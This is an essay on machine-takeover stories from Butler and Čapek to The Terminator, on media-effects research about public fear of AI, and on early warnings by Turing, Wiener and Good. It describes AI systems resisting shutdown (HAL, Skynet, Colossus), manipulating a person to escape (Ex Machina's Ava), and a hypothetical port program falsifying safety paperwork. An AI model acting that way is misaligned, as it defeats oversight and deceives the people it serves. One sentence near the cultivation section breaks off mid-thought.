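# Stories of Machine Takeover, Stephen Hawking's Warnings and Public Fear of AI

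## What the machine-takeover story is and what can be asked about it

In a machine-takeover story, informally called a "robocalypse", machines escape human control and then rule, replace or exterminate humanity. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have told such stories for more than a century, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", to *The Terminator* (1984) and its many successors. When people discuss the same outcome as a possible real event, they call it AI takeover. Some scientists think it is a serious possibility, and the physicist Stephen Hawking became the most famous of them when he said so in public. Others think the prospect is remote and partly blame the films for public worry about it.

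### Four things that films usually join

The typical film machine is sentient (it can feel or have experiences), highly intelligent (it can solve hard problems) and hostile (it wants to hurt people). It also has a body, usually a metal one. These four properties need not occur together, though films often introduce them all in a single scene, in which a computer "wakes up" and starts killing.

At an imaginary container port, a crane moves boxes along a fixed track. It is a robot with a body, but it has no feelings, no ill will and hardly any intelligence. A planning program schedules the ships and drafts contracts better than the port's lawyers, and it has no body, feelings or ill will. A rival firm has slipped a forty-line virus into the network that only disables alarms, so that dockers get hurt. The virus is hostile and has very little intelligence. One could fairly object that the hostility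 belongs to whoever wrote it, but the dockers get hurt either way. Finally, a student in the port office has a simulated snail on her laptop that, we will suppose, feels something when simulated salt touches it. Nobody knows whether software could feel anything, so the snail only illustrates that feeling and intelligence are different properties.

Now suppose the port's owners told the planning program to keep waiting times down. Safety inspections lengthen waiting times, so the program falsifies the paperwork that would have triggered them. The program has misaligned goals, meaning that the AI system's aims differ from what its makers or users want. This kind of trouble requires some intelligence and a badly chosen aim, but not sentience, hatred or a robot.

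Unlike the port's program, which is good at port business, a superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including designing AI systems. This last ability is the basis for the idea of an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in capability that would follow if machines could repeatedly design better machines. Self-improvement could be explosive or slow, depending on whether each round of design takes less or more time than the one before. If the first machine needs a year to design its successor and every later round takes half as long as the previous one, then any number of rounds would fit within two years, unless a physical limit intervenes. If every later round instead takes twice as long because the easy improvements have run out, the tenth successor arrives after 1,023 years.

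An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people lived comfortably as the permanent wards of machines could count. A takeover that people reversed after ten terrible years would probably not. An asteroid or a pandemic could also pose an existential risk.

### Three questions that people run together

Did the stories influence the scientists who warn about AI? Do they influence the public? And do they describe the risk correctly?

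Even if people fear AI because they have seen *The Terminator*, it does not follow that there is nothing to fear, though this inference is common. A child who learns from a cartoon that some mushrooms are deadly is right, even though the cartoon is a poor source. Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policy-makers and studied media coverage, objected to this sort of reasoning in 2010. As Pintér (2026) reports in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, AI and robots, she argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, attributing public worry about a technology to films so that they need not answer it. She also found a double standard, in which fiction may inspire experts but can only mislead everybody else. Her argument doesn't show that the public's worries are correct, but it does mean that someone still has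 to examine them.

A scientist may have first met the idea of machine rule in a paperback at twelve and worked out an argument for it, good or bad, at forty. That argument should be judged on its premises, wherever the idea came from. The origin does matter when the story is a person's only reason for the belief. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good plot, so a film is close to worthless as evidence about what AI systems will do, and someone with no other reason for the belief should hold it tentatively.

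Stories that influence scientists don't necessarily influence the public, who may have read other books or none. Stories can also influence people without frightening them. A robot film might make a viewer eager for robots, or so used to the plot that any real warning sounds like fiction. A story could also be only partly correct, if it is right that people might lose control of their machines but wrong about how and why.

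### How a story could change a belief

Researchers have proposed several ways media might change what people believe. Of these, cultivation, framing and transportation matter most for fiction about machines.

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium's recurring images shifts what viewers believe about the world. George Gerbner, its originator, and four colleagues set it out in a chapter of *Media Effects* (2002), edited by Bryant and Zillmann. They studied the pattern that runs through television drama, news and commercials over many years, though they did not rule out that a particular programme might have an effect. Their method has two main steps. Coders watch week-long samples of television drama and record the images that recur. The researchers then turn these into survey questions that have a "television answer", and put the questions to light and heavy viewers. In the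 classic version, described in Simply Psychology's *Cultivation Theory*, respondents estimated things like their weekly odds of becoming a crime victim, and heavy viewers gave the television answer far more often. Gerbner's team calls the gap between heavy and light viewers in the same demographic group the "cultivation differential".

Under cultivation theory, people who have spent decades watching intelligent machines turn hostile might come to believe that such machines do so, provided that television presents them that way most of the time. Watching *The Terminator* once should have no measurable effect. Many later researchers have narrowed the theory to single genres and count only the viewing of, say, science fiction. The chapter in Bryant and Zillmann contains an objection: people who watch more of one kind of programme mostly watch more of every kind, so an apparent genre effect may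 be an effect of total viewing. AURA Lab's *cultivation theory*, a university reference page, treats that dispute as open. It also points out that Gerbner built the theory when three networks dominated American television, whereas two neighbours using streaming services may have no programme in common.

Framing works on a much smaller scale. To frame an issue is to present it so that some aspects stand out and others recede. The political communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*, held that a frame typically offers up to four things: a definition of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a suggested remedy. The machine-takeover story can offer all four. The problem is machines out of control, the cause is a computer waking up, the moral judgement is that its makers were arrogant, and the remedy is the off switch. Because a frame also leaves things out, a reader who thinks of AI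 trouble as a machine waking up may never ask who chose the machine's goal.

The standard demonstration, which Entman retells, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that 200 people "will be saved" under the cautious programme, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when told that 400 people "will die". Films could matter without directly persuading anyone, by adding to what Entman calls the culture's stock of common frames. He notes that even a passing mention can be highly salient if it fits ideas the reader already has. A single mention of "Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, might therefore affect readers more than a page of careful explanation.

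Transportation is the degree to which a reader or viewer is absorbed in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a merging of attention, mental imagery and feeling, and measured it with fifteen questionnaire items, including one on whether the reader's mind had wandered. In three of their four experiments, people read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that the story implied. In one experiment, highly absorbed readers also found fewer things in the text that seemed false. Green and Brock proposed that absorbed readers are less able, or less inclined, to argue with what they read.

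That finding alone doesn't show that absorption changes readers' minds, because people who are easily absorbed may also be easily convinced. So in the last experiment, with a different story, Green and Brock told some readers to look out for words too hard for a fourth-grader. Those readers were less absorbed and agreed with the story less. This is the paper's best evidence that absorption helps persuade readers.

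Labelling a story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference, so knowing that a film is fiction may not stop it from influencing viewers. A later review, *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), reports that readers generalise from a story even after researchers have told them that the case is not typical, and that they tend to pick up general claims rather than details of the fictional setting. A viewer of *The Terminator* might well therefore come to believe that a sufficiently clever machine turns on its makers, without coming to believe in Skynet. This is an extrapolation, because the story tested, about a murder in a shopping mall, is much closer to ordinary life than a film about a cyborg from the future.

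### What each kind of evidence can show

Almost no research on audiences helps determine whether the stories describe the risk correctly. That requires arguments about how AI systems work and tests of the systems themselves. There are several kinds of evidence on the stories' influence, each with its own gaps.

The main evidence of whether these stories influenced scientists comes from lectures, letters and memoirs. A mathematician who names a novel in a lecture about machines had certainly heard of it, but he may have reached his idea on his own and added the novel to please the audience. A letter written before he formed the idea is better evidence than a memoir written forty years later. If a scientist never mentions a story, that is only weak evidence that it didn't influence him, because few people cite what they read as teenagers.

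Researchers can count how often articles about AI carry a picture of a film robot or mention extinction, and track whether that has changed over time, but these counts don't measure how readers interpreted the articles. Entman argued that a frame researchers detect in a text may have no influence on its audience, because salience depends on what readers already think and know. He also criticized coders who add up positive and negative remarks without giving more weight to prominent ones, such as those in headlines.

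Surveys can show how many people say they are afraid of AI, and which people. If a survey finds that people who watch more robot films are also more afraid of AI, that alone doesn't explain why. The films may have frightened them, but as Simply Psychology observes of television and crime, the link fits equally well with fearful people choosing to watch more. Both could be true, with each reinforcing the other, or some other factor may cause both the viewing and the fear.

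That last possibility is easy to underrate, as an invented example shows. Take 100 young adults and 100 old ones. Among the young, 80 watch robot films, and half of both viewers and non-viewers fear AI. Among the old, 20 watch robot films, and a fifth of both groups fear AI. The films have no effect on anyone. Yet 44 of the 100 viewers are afraid (40 young and 4 old), compared with only 26 of the 100 non-viewers (10 young and 16 old). Comparing viewers with non-viewers of the same age removes the gap, which is why cultivation researchers compare people within demographic groups. This works only for factors that researchers measured, and it doesn't rule out that fearful people choose frightening films. A missing correlation doesn't prove that the films are harmless either, because if they frighten some viewers while other frightened people avoid them, the two effects can cancel out.

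Gerbner and his colleagues considered the question of which comes first "misleading and irrelevant". People grow up surrounded by television, they argued, so there is no earlier, untouched state to compare with, and viewing is both a cause and a part of a person's outlook. I think — or rather, anyone should grant —

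## The stories, from Butler and Čapek to The Terminator and after

The idea that machines might come to rule people is older than the word "robot". Samuel Butler, an Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand and later became a novelist, published it in 1863, fifty-seven years before Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* Butler's machines never hurt anyone. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, noted in its findings from four workshops in 2017 and 2018 that stories about intelligent machines in general go back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, and that people's hopes and fears have changed along with the technology. The machines in takeover stories have included steam engines, factory hands, missile computers and a vengeful phone assistant.

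### Butler's machines take over without a fight

Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) as a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In it he applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines. He argued that machines develop far faster than animals or plants, and that human use does for them what natural selection does for living things. He wrote that inventors kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would one day serve them as intellect serves people. Humans would then be the inferior race, and would live with machines roughly as horses and dogs live with humans.

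Butler thought this might be quite comfortable. The machines would have "no evil passions", and they would have reason to be kind because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their successors. He allowed that they might eventually reproduce without help, though he considered this a remote prospect. People become more dependent each year, as more of them spend their lives tending machines, but the machines never attack them. Butler himself makes the only call to violence. He wants "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if his readers find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

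Some of this is obviously a joke, though it's hard to tell how much. But the argument about dependence works even if the machines feel nothing and aren't hostile.

Butler later recalled, in a preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872), that the newspaper article was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel's narrator finds a country whose people abolished most of their machinery after reading a scholar's treatise, and he reproduces the treatise in the chapters called *The Book of the Machines*. The scholar spends more time on consciousness than Cellarius did. He argues that machines could still develop more consciousness than the little they have now, since a mollusc doesn't have much either. He even finds a "low cunning" in the potato, which sends its shoots towards the cellar window. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He also doubts that human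 moral influence would restrain them, because he would never count on a machine to have a conscience.

His countrymen are convinced and, after a civil war, destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that period after a long argument over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle. So in *Erewhon*, a ban prevents the takeover. The mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel in a lecture in 1951.

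### Čapek's workers revolt

Machines had already rebelled in *The Wreck of the World* (1889), a novel by "William Grove", but few people remember it. Čapek's play became known abroad and spread the word "robot", which comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of a serf.

Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. The factory of Rossum's Universal Robots mixes the flesh in vats and spins the nerves on spools. Old Rossum, a scientist, discovered the artificial living matter while trying to show that he could do without God. A younger Rossum, an engineer, saw that it could be used to make workers, and left out everything a worker doesn't need, such as joy or a liking for music. When the play begins, the general manager, Harry Domin, is shipping robots all over the world and promising that goods will soon cost almost nothing and that nobody will have to work.

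At this stage the robots appear to feel nothing. They don't mind dying, and they injure themselves because nothing hurts. So Dr Gall, the head of the factory's physiological department, works on giving them pain, for purely commercial reasons. Helena, a visitor who came to liberate the robots and stayed to marry Domin, pities them, and at her request Gall later makes some of them more like people.

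Ten years later, human workers have rioted against the robots, governments have armed the robots and used them as soldiers, and women have stopped having children. The robots form an organisation and print a manifesto that orders robots everywhere to kill all humans and then get back to work. They storm the factory and spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. But Helena has burned the only copy of the manufacturing formula, so the robots cannot make more of themselves and will eventually wear out. In the last scene, two robots fall in love and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist, now an old man and the last human, sends them off as a new Adam and Eve who may be able to have children.

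As they wait to be killed, the managers in Čapek's play argue about why the robots revolted. Gall blames himself for having altered the robots. Busman, who runs the commercial side, thinks Gall changed too few to matter, a few hundred out of millions. He blames demand, because the whole world wanted cheap labour and the factory kept supplying it until the robots vastly outnumbered people. One of the robots' leaders later gives Alquist a third explanation, that killing and ruling is what people do, as anyone can learn from a history book. Čapek does not say which explanation is right. Busman's is arguably the most disturbing, since customers wanting cheap labour could cause the revolt without a mad scientist or any particular mistake.

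Čapek was writing about mass production, a war that had killed millions of men, and a workers' revolution in Russia three years earlier. Without the vats, *R.U.R.* is a play about a labour force with good reason to rebel. Hermann (2023), who studies AI in science fiction, argues that the wish to tell a dramatic story comes first and calls for certain kinds of AI, such as humanoid robots or almighty systems, which can then be metaphors for other social issues. *R.U.R.* fits this description well, and a spectator who takes it as a play about workers may leave with no new opinion about machines.

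### Asimov's objection to the plot

Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and one of the most widely read science-fiction authors, grew up on magazine stories in which robots destroy their makers, and he got tired of them. From 1940 he published stories in which robots are industrial products, designed by engineers who have thought about what could go wrong. The first, "Robbie", is about a robot nursemaid and the child who adores it.

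Asimov explained his objection in the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964). The old plot applied to machinery the moral of *Frankenstein*, that there are things people should not try to know. He answered that knowledge has always been dangerous and the sensible response has been to make it safer. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and electric wires have insulation. A robot would have safeguards too, and engineers would improve any that were imperfect. He called the irrational fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex" and gave it to many of his human characters.

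Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. And it must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second. The laws are ranked, but in the stories they work more like forces of varying strength. In "Runaround" an expensive robot on Mercury, built with an extra-strong Third Law, receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. At a certain distance the weak order and the strong self-protection balance, and the robot runs in circles around the pool while two men wait for the selenium they need to survive.

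Asimov's robots constantly go wrong without rebelling, because he needed laws with gaps and built each story around one. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the manufacturer leaves out the clause about inaction for a few robots that work near radiation, because they keep "rescuing" technicians. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Kanta Dihal, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls the Laws "a storytelling device" and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them.

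Asimov also ended up writing a takeover story. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines run the world economy and have concluded that humanity would come to harm without them. They therefore gently arrange for people who oppose them to lose influence, and Calvin approves. Jack Williamson had already used much the same idea, of machines that take over without hating anyone, for horror in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His robots, built "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", forbid everything risky and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

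### Computers in charge of missiles

By the 1960s, film-makers and novelists had a new kind of machine to write about, the computer. *Fantasies, power and humanity*, from Germany's cultural institute, the Goethe-Institut, describes the screen AI of the 1960s and 70s as mostly a bodiless supercomputer with a distorted voice and blinking lights. Governments were connecting computers to radar stations and air defences at the time, and a nuclear attack would have left leaders only minutes to decide how to respond.

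D. F. Jones built his novel *Colossus* (1966) on that problem, and Joseph Sargent filmed it in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Dr Charles Forbin designs a computer to control America's nuclear missiles without fear or anger, and the government seals it up so that nobody, including the president, can interfere. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines demand a connection. When the leaders cut the line, the computers launch missiles until the leaders restore it. Forbin's side then tries to disarm the missiles secretly, but Colossus notices and more people die. At the end it offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death.

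The designers of Colossus wanted a machine that would prevent war, and they got one. The plot doesn't require Colossus to have feelings. The designers made it impossible to switch off because they worried about enemies, and this leaves them helpless against it.

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls a single spaceship and doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. It reports a fault that seems not to exist, reads the astronauts' lips as they discuss disconnecting it, and kills four of the five crew before the survivor, Dave Bowman, removes its memory units. *AI might be watching you* (2026), an ABC News guide to AI on screen, describes HAL as "maliciously" eliminating the astronauts. That's a natural reading of the film, since Kubrick explains very little, but Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with him, gave a different explanation in his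 novel. There, HAL's instructions to hide the mission's real purpose from the crew conflict with its duty to report information accurately, and the strain leads to the fault. When faced with disconnection, HAL defends itself and the mission.

2001: A Space Odyssey leaves open whether HAL is sentient. When an interviewer asks whether HAL has emotions, Bowman replies that it acts as though it does, because its programmers wanted it to be easy to talk to, but that he doesn't think anyone can truthfully say whether it does. When HAL later says that it is afraid, the audience still can't tell whether it feels fear.

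### The Terminator and its sequel

When people name a machine-takeover film, it is usually James Cameron's *The Terminator*, though very little of this low-budget chase film is about the takeover. A machine that looks like a man arrives in Los Angeles in 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress whose unborn son will lead the human resistance in 2029. A soldier, Kyle Reese, follows it back in time to protect her. Viewers learn about the machines' rise from a few lines Reese speaks while he and Sarah are hiding.

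According to Reese, the military built a network of defence computers called Skynet, connected it to everything and trusted it to run it all. Then it "got smart", saw all people as a threat, not just those on the other side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. It started a nuclear war, and its machines rounded up the survivors. Reese dies, Sarah crushes the Terminator in a hydraulic press, and she drives off towards the war she now expects. In Reese's future, however, the humans have just beaten Skynet, which is why it tried to kill Connor in the past.

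In *The Terminator* (1984), nobody tries to switch Skynet off. The attempt first appears in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), where a Terminator gives a fuller history. The air force puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence and removes human decisions. Skynet learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware one night in August 1997, and its operators panic and try to pull the plug. It responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counter-strike will destroy its enemies at home. ABC News, like most people, merges the two accounts, but they give Skynet different grounds for attacking. In the first film it judges humanity to be dangerous before anyone has acted against it, while in the second the attempt to shut it down gives it evidence of the danger.

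The sequel also changes who made Skynet. Cyberdyne, a computer company, has salvaged an arm and a chip from the first Terminator, and its engineer Miles Dyson designs the new processor by studying them. Skynet is therefore based on technology from a machine it later builds, so nobody fully invents it. Dyson is a decent family man who is appalled when he learns what his work will do, and he dies blowing up his laboratory. The heroes destroy the chip and the arm, and the war may never happen, though the next sequel brings it back.

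Both films deal much less than *R.U.R.* with how people treat machines. Čapek's robots are millions of separate workers who share a grievance. They organise, issue a manifesto and recognise Alquist as one of their own. Helena sympathises with them, and an audience can too. Skynet is a single system that nobody has exploited, and its grievance, in the sequel, is that its operators tried to shut it down. Treating the robots better, or making fewer of them, might have prevented Čapek's revolt. It's hard to see what anyone could have offered Skynet except a believable promise never to switch it off.

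Sentience also matters more in the play than in *The Terminator*. The robots' capacity for pain and resentment may have caused their revolt, and their capacity for love redeems them at the end. Skynet's "self-awareness" only allows it to notice that it exists and that people could stop it. A program with no inner life could reach the same conclusion from a diagram of its own power supply.

The stories also differ about the remedy. Once the robots are everywhere, Čapek's managers can do nothing but count their money, and Busman dies on an electrified fence trying to buy off the crowd with it. In the 1991 Terminator film, trying to switch off the computer starts the war, though the film is usually remembered as a lesson about the off switch. Its characters succeed by destroying the technology years earlier, which is roughly what the Erewhonians did. Cameron drew on the nuclear fears of his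 time, when the superpowers could have destroyed each other within an hour. The computer in *WarGames*, released a year before *The Terminator*, nearly starts such a war but then chooses not to.

### Networks, search engines and chatbots

In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, the machines have already won. Humans created an artificial intelligence early in the twenty-first century, it produced a race of machines, and the two sides went to war. The rebel leader Morpheus says nobody knows who struck first, but he knows that humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines now grow people in pods, draw energy from their bodies and keep their minds busy in a simulation of 1999. This would not work as a power source, because a body gives back less energy than its food contains, but the setting made sense to audiences who had just started spending their evenings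 online. The hero, a hacker, learns to break the simulation's rules, and at the end he promises to show everyone else.

At least one of the machines in *The Matrix* has feelings. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, complains at length about the smell. Four years later *The Animatrix*, a collection of animated shorts, gave the war between humans and machines a history much like Čapek's. Robots do humanity's work, and one of them kills an owner who was about to scrap it. People respond with massacres, and the surviving robots found a country, which the human governments attack.

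In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the owner of the world's leading search engine, has built a robot called Ava, partly from its users' searches. He invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his house to judge whether she is conscious. Ava learns that Nathan replaces each model with the next, persuades Caleb that she cares for him, and uses him to escape. She and another robot stab Nathan, and she leaves by helicopter with Caleb still locked in the house. Garland never reveals whether she feels anything, and Caleb's opinion is poor evidence because she has a reason to influence it. Ava doesn't take over anything, so whether the film belongs with the takeover stories depends on what one imagines her doing next.

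More recent films have mostly recombined these parts:

- In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), an animated comedy, a phone assistant whose inventor has replaced her with a newer product orders an army of household robots to round up all humans. One family's dog saves the world, because the robots cannot decide whether he is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread, and short-circuit.
- The doll in *M3GAN*, which reached most cinemas in January 2023, has instructions to protect a girl from harm and starts killing whoever upsets her. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) her makers rebuild her to fight a military robot based on her design, so the killer of one film is the protector of the next, just as in *Terminator 2*.
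- *The Creator* (2023) takes the robots' side. The United States blames AI for a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles and hunts robots across Asia, while the robots maintain that a human error caused the blast and mostly want to be left alone.
- In *Atlas* (2024) a robot leads an uprising and an analyst who distrusts all AI can beat it only by learning to trust the AI in her armoured suit.
- *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) sends a man from the future into a Los Angeles diner to recruit the customers against a rogue AI.

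The villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films is a program, but *The Wild Robot* (2024), which came out in the same period, is about a stranded service robot that raises a gosling. Selected examples like these can't show whether hostile machines now dominate the screen.

### What kinds of hope and fear the stories contain

The best-known attempt to put the stories in order comes from Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 works, fictional and nonfictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. (The films here are only illustrations.)

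- **Immortality and inhumanity.** People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity on the way. In *Transcendence* (2014) a dying scientist's wife uploads his mind, and his friends doubt that the result is still him.
- **Ease and obsolescence.** People hope for a life free of work and fear becoming redundant. The passengers in *WALL-E* (2008) have had both for centuries.
- **Gratification and alienation.** People hope that AI will fulfil their desires and fear that they will stop needing one another, as in *Her* (2013), where a lonely man falls in love with his operating system.
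- **Dominance and uprising.** People hope that AI will give them power over others and fear that it will turn against them.

The takeover story belongs to the last pair, dominance and uprising. For Cave and Dihal, control links each hope to its fear, as *Colossus* and *The Terminator* clearly show. In both, a government wants an unbeatable weapon and loses control of the one it gets. *R.U.R.* fits less neatly. Domin wants to abolish work, so the play starts with ease, moves to obsolescence when people stop having children, and reaches uprising only after governments have turned the robots into soldiers. Butler's letter to The Press involves only ease and obsolescence, yet it still ends with machines in charge. Humans can therefore lose control without an uprising, though films usually show one.

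Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, uses the four pairs to examine popular films, including *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*, and regards such films as possible cautionary tales. The scheme is good for that kind of reading, but it can't show how common uprising stories are, because it sorts fears into types without counting them.

### How common hostile machines are

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), Saffari, Hosseini and two fellow roboticists from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran identified 108 distinct robots in 134 science-fiction films and coded each one's appearance, intelligence, job and behaviour. They describe the films as among the best, but required only a score above 5 out of 10 from users of the website IMDb. The list also includes television series such as *Humans* and *Futurama*. About a third of the titles came out in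 the last five years covered, and fewer than 6 percent date from before 1980, so the study is mainly about recent cinema.

Of 59 robots with a servant's or assistant's role, 49 showed considerable loyalty to their owners and 10 were disloyal. The list includes R2-D2 of *Star Wars* and Baymax, the inflatable carer of *Big Hero 6*. But that 83 percent overstates the loyalty of film robots in general, because it leaves out robots in other roles, including soldiers such as the Terminators. Saffari and colleagues also classified the whole set as good, evil, both, neutral or merely a tool, except for eight they could not place. They gave the results only as a chart, without numbers in the text, so the study offers no usable percentage of evil robots.

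Even a number would need interpreting, because the researchers counted a robot once even if it appeared in several films, but gave each new model its own entry. The *Terminator* series therefore supplies six of the 108 robots. The original model, the T-800, is a murderer in the 1984 film and a bodyguard in the 1991 film, but has only one entry. The researchers did the coding themselves and report no check by independent coders. They acknowledge that nearly all the films were in English and that leaving out Japanese animation was a serious gap. They also give 27 films out of 134 as 12 percent, when the correct figure is 20 percent.

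Their less controversial counts are probably sound, and they support the idea that films combine traits that could occur separately. Of the 108 robots, 74 have a humanoid body, and 68 of those interact with people at close to a human level. Film-makers show little interest in robots of limited intelligence. According to Saffari and colleagues, a fictional robot that is clever enough tends to regard itself as a living being and want to survive, and it may then see destroying humans as a step towards survival. They also note that people in these films often abuse robots, and suggest that screenwriters use the abuse to write about racism and class, as Čapek did a century earlier.

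A smaller study, *Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024), is clearer on hostility. It analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. Film-makers emphasised either a robot's extreme social skills or its violent and destructive motives, and the sociable kind was slightly more common. Relations between humans and robots were either friendly or antagonistic, with little in between. The restriction to social robots probably favours friendly portrayals, since it excludes machines such as a missile computer with no body.

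A much larger project, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), seems to point the other way. It examined decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works and reported that only 21.2 percent matched what human judges wanted. I would put very little weight on that figure as a measure of how hostile fictional machines are. The researchers wanted test questions for real AI models, not a survey of fiction. They asked a language model to list works in which a machine makes an ethical or unethical choice, and then to recall the critical moments without consulting the books or films. A story about a consistently helpful robot produces few such moments. The model also got some plots wrong, and the researchers themselves point out that it incorrectly had Skynet launching its missiles to preserve life on the planet. In addition, the human judgements cover only 51 questions.

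Taken together, the counts don't support the common impression that fictional robots are usually villains. According to cultivation theory, viewers absorb whatever pattern recurs across what they watch, so if friendly robots are about as common as violent ones, heavy viewers should not come away with a simple belief that machines turn on people. But counting titles is a crude way to measure what people have seen, because a film that hundreds of millions have watched counts the same as one that went straight to a streaming service. It also treats all robots as equally memorable. *Terminator 2* has one robot that learns to protect a boy and another that tries to kill him, so it would count as balanced, even though it also shows a nuclear war.

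## What earlier scientists took from fiction

Most of the scientists' warnings predate the famous films. In 1951, thirty-three years before *The Terminator*, Turing already expected machines to take control, and by 1959 the statistician I. J. Good had written that they might exterminate humanity. If these men got the idea from fiction, it came from novels, magazines and fairy tales, and several of the men named the stories they had in mind.

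A scientist who mentions a story may have got an idea from it, may be using it to illustrate an idea he reached some other way, or may want the publicity that a familiar story attracts. One mention can serve all three purposes, but there are ways to tell them apart. If the story was the source, the scientist must have known it before he had the idea, and his argument may share some odd detail with it. If it was only an illustration, the argument works just as well without it. A story told for publicity usually appears where the public will hear it.

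### Butler on the radio, and the monkey's paw

Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect machines to be in charge eventually, and referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*.

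Turing's argument doesn't depend on Butler. The scholar in *Erewhon* worried about how fast machines were evolving and how dependent people had become on them, whereas Turing's reasons concern learning, lifespan and conversation. Turing seems to have used the novel as a convenient illustration for a radio audience.

Turing, however, knew Butler's book well. His best-known paper on machine thought, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), cites the exact chapters that contain *The Book of the Machines*. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article that compares his remarks with Stephen Hawking's, points out that Turing and Butler both wrote of humans being "superseded". This is weak evidence of Butler's influence, since the word is common, and when Turing used it in another 1951 broadcast he compared the danger to being superseded by the pig or the rat. Knowing when he first read Butler would help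 more, but neither the paper nor the talks give a date.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), also brought up Butler. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they thought a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. He countered with the example of a checkers program that kept a record of past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener added that a fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, so a person with a working off switch may not know to use it until too late.

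He then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. He also gave an everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

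Wiener set these examples beside old tales about magic. The sorcerer's apprentice gets a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener thought magic in such tales carries out requests literally, and he concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The genie in the *Arabian Nights*, his remaining example, fits less well because it understands the fisherman but wants to kill him.

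The war game and the bottle factory make Wiener's point without magic, and the checkers program was real. But he had been using the genie for a long time. In a 1949 essay, which Vice quotes, he warned that the genie would not willingly go back in the bottle and that people had no reason to expect it to be well disposed to them. Granting a wish too literally is also exactly the mistake he feared machines would make. It isn't clear from these texts whether he saw the danger in machines first and then remembered the tales, or whether the tales taught him what to look for. Publicity was probably a lesser reason for using them, since he first gave the paper as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose members presumably would have listened without the tales.

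In "The Monkey's Paw", the story Wiener took from fiction, the paw does what the father asked. Nobody rebels or rules, so it is not a machine-takeover story.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph. With one step added that he left unstated (the fourth), it runs as follows:

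1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human could.
4. Humans designed the first such machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
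6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

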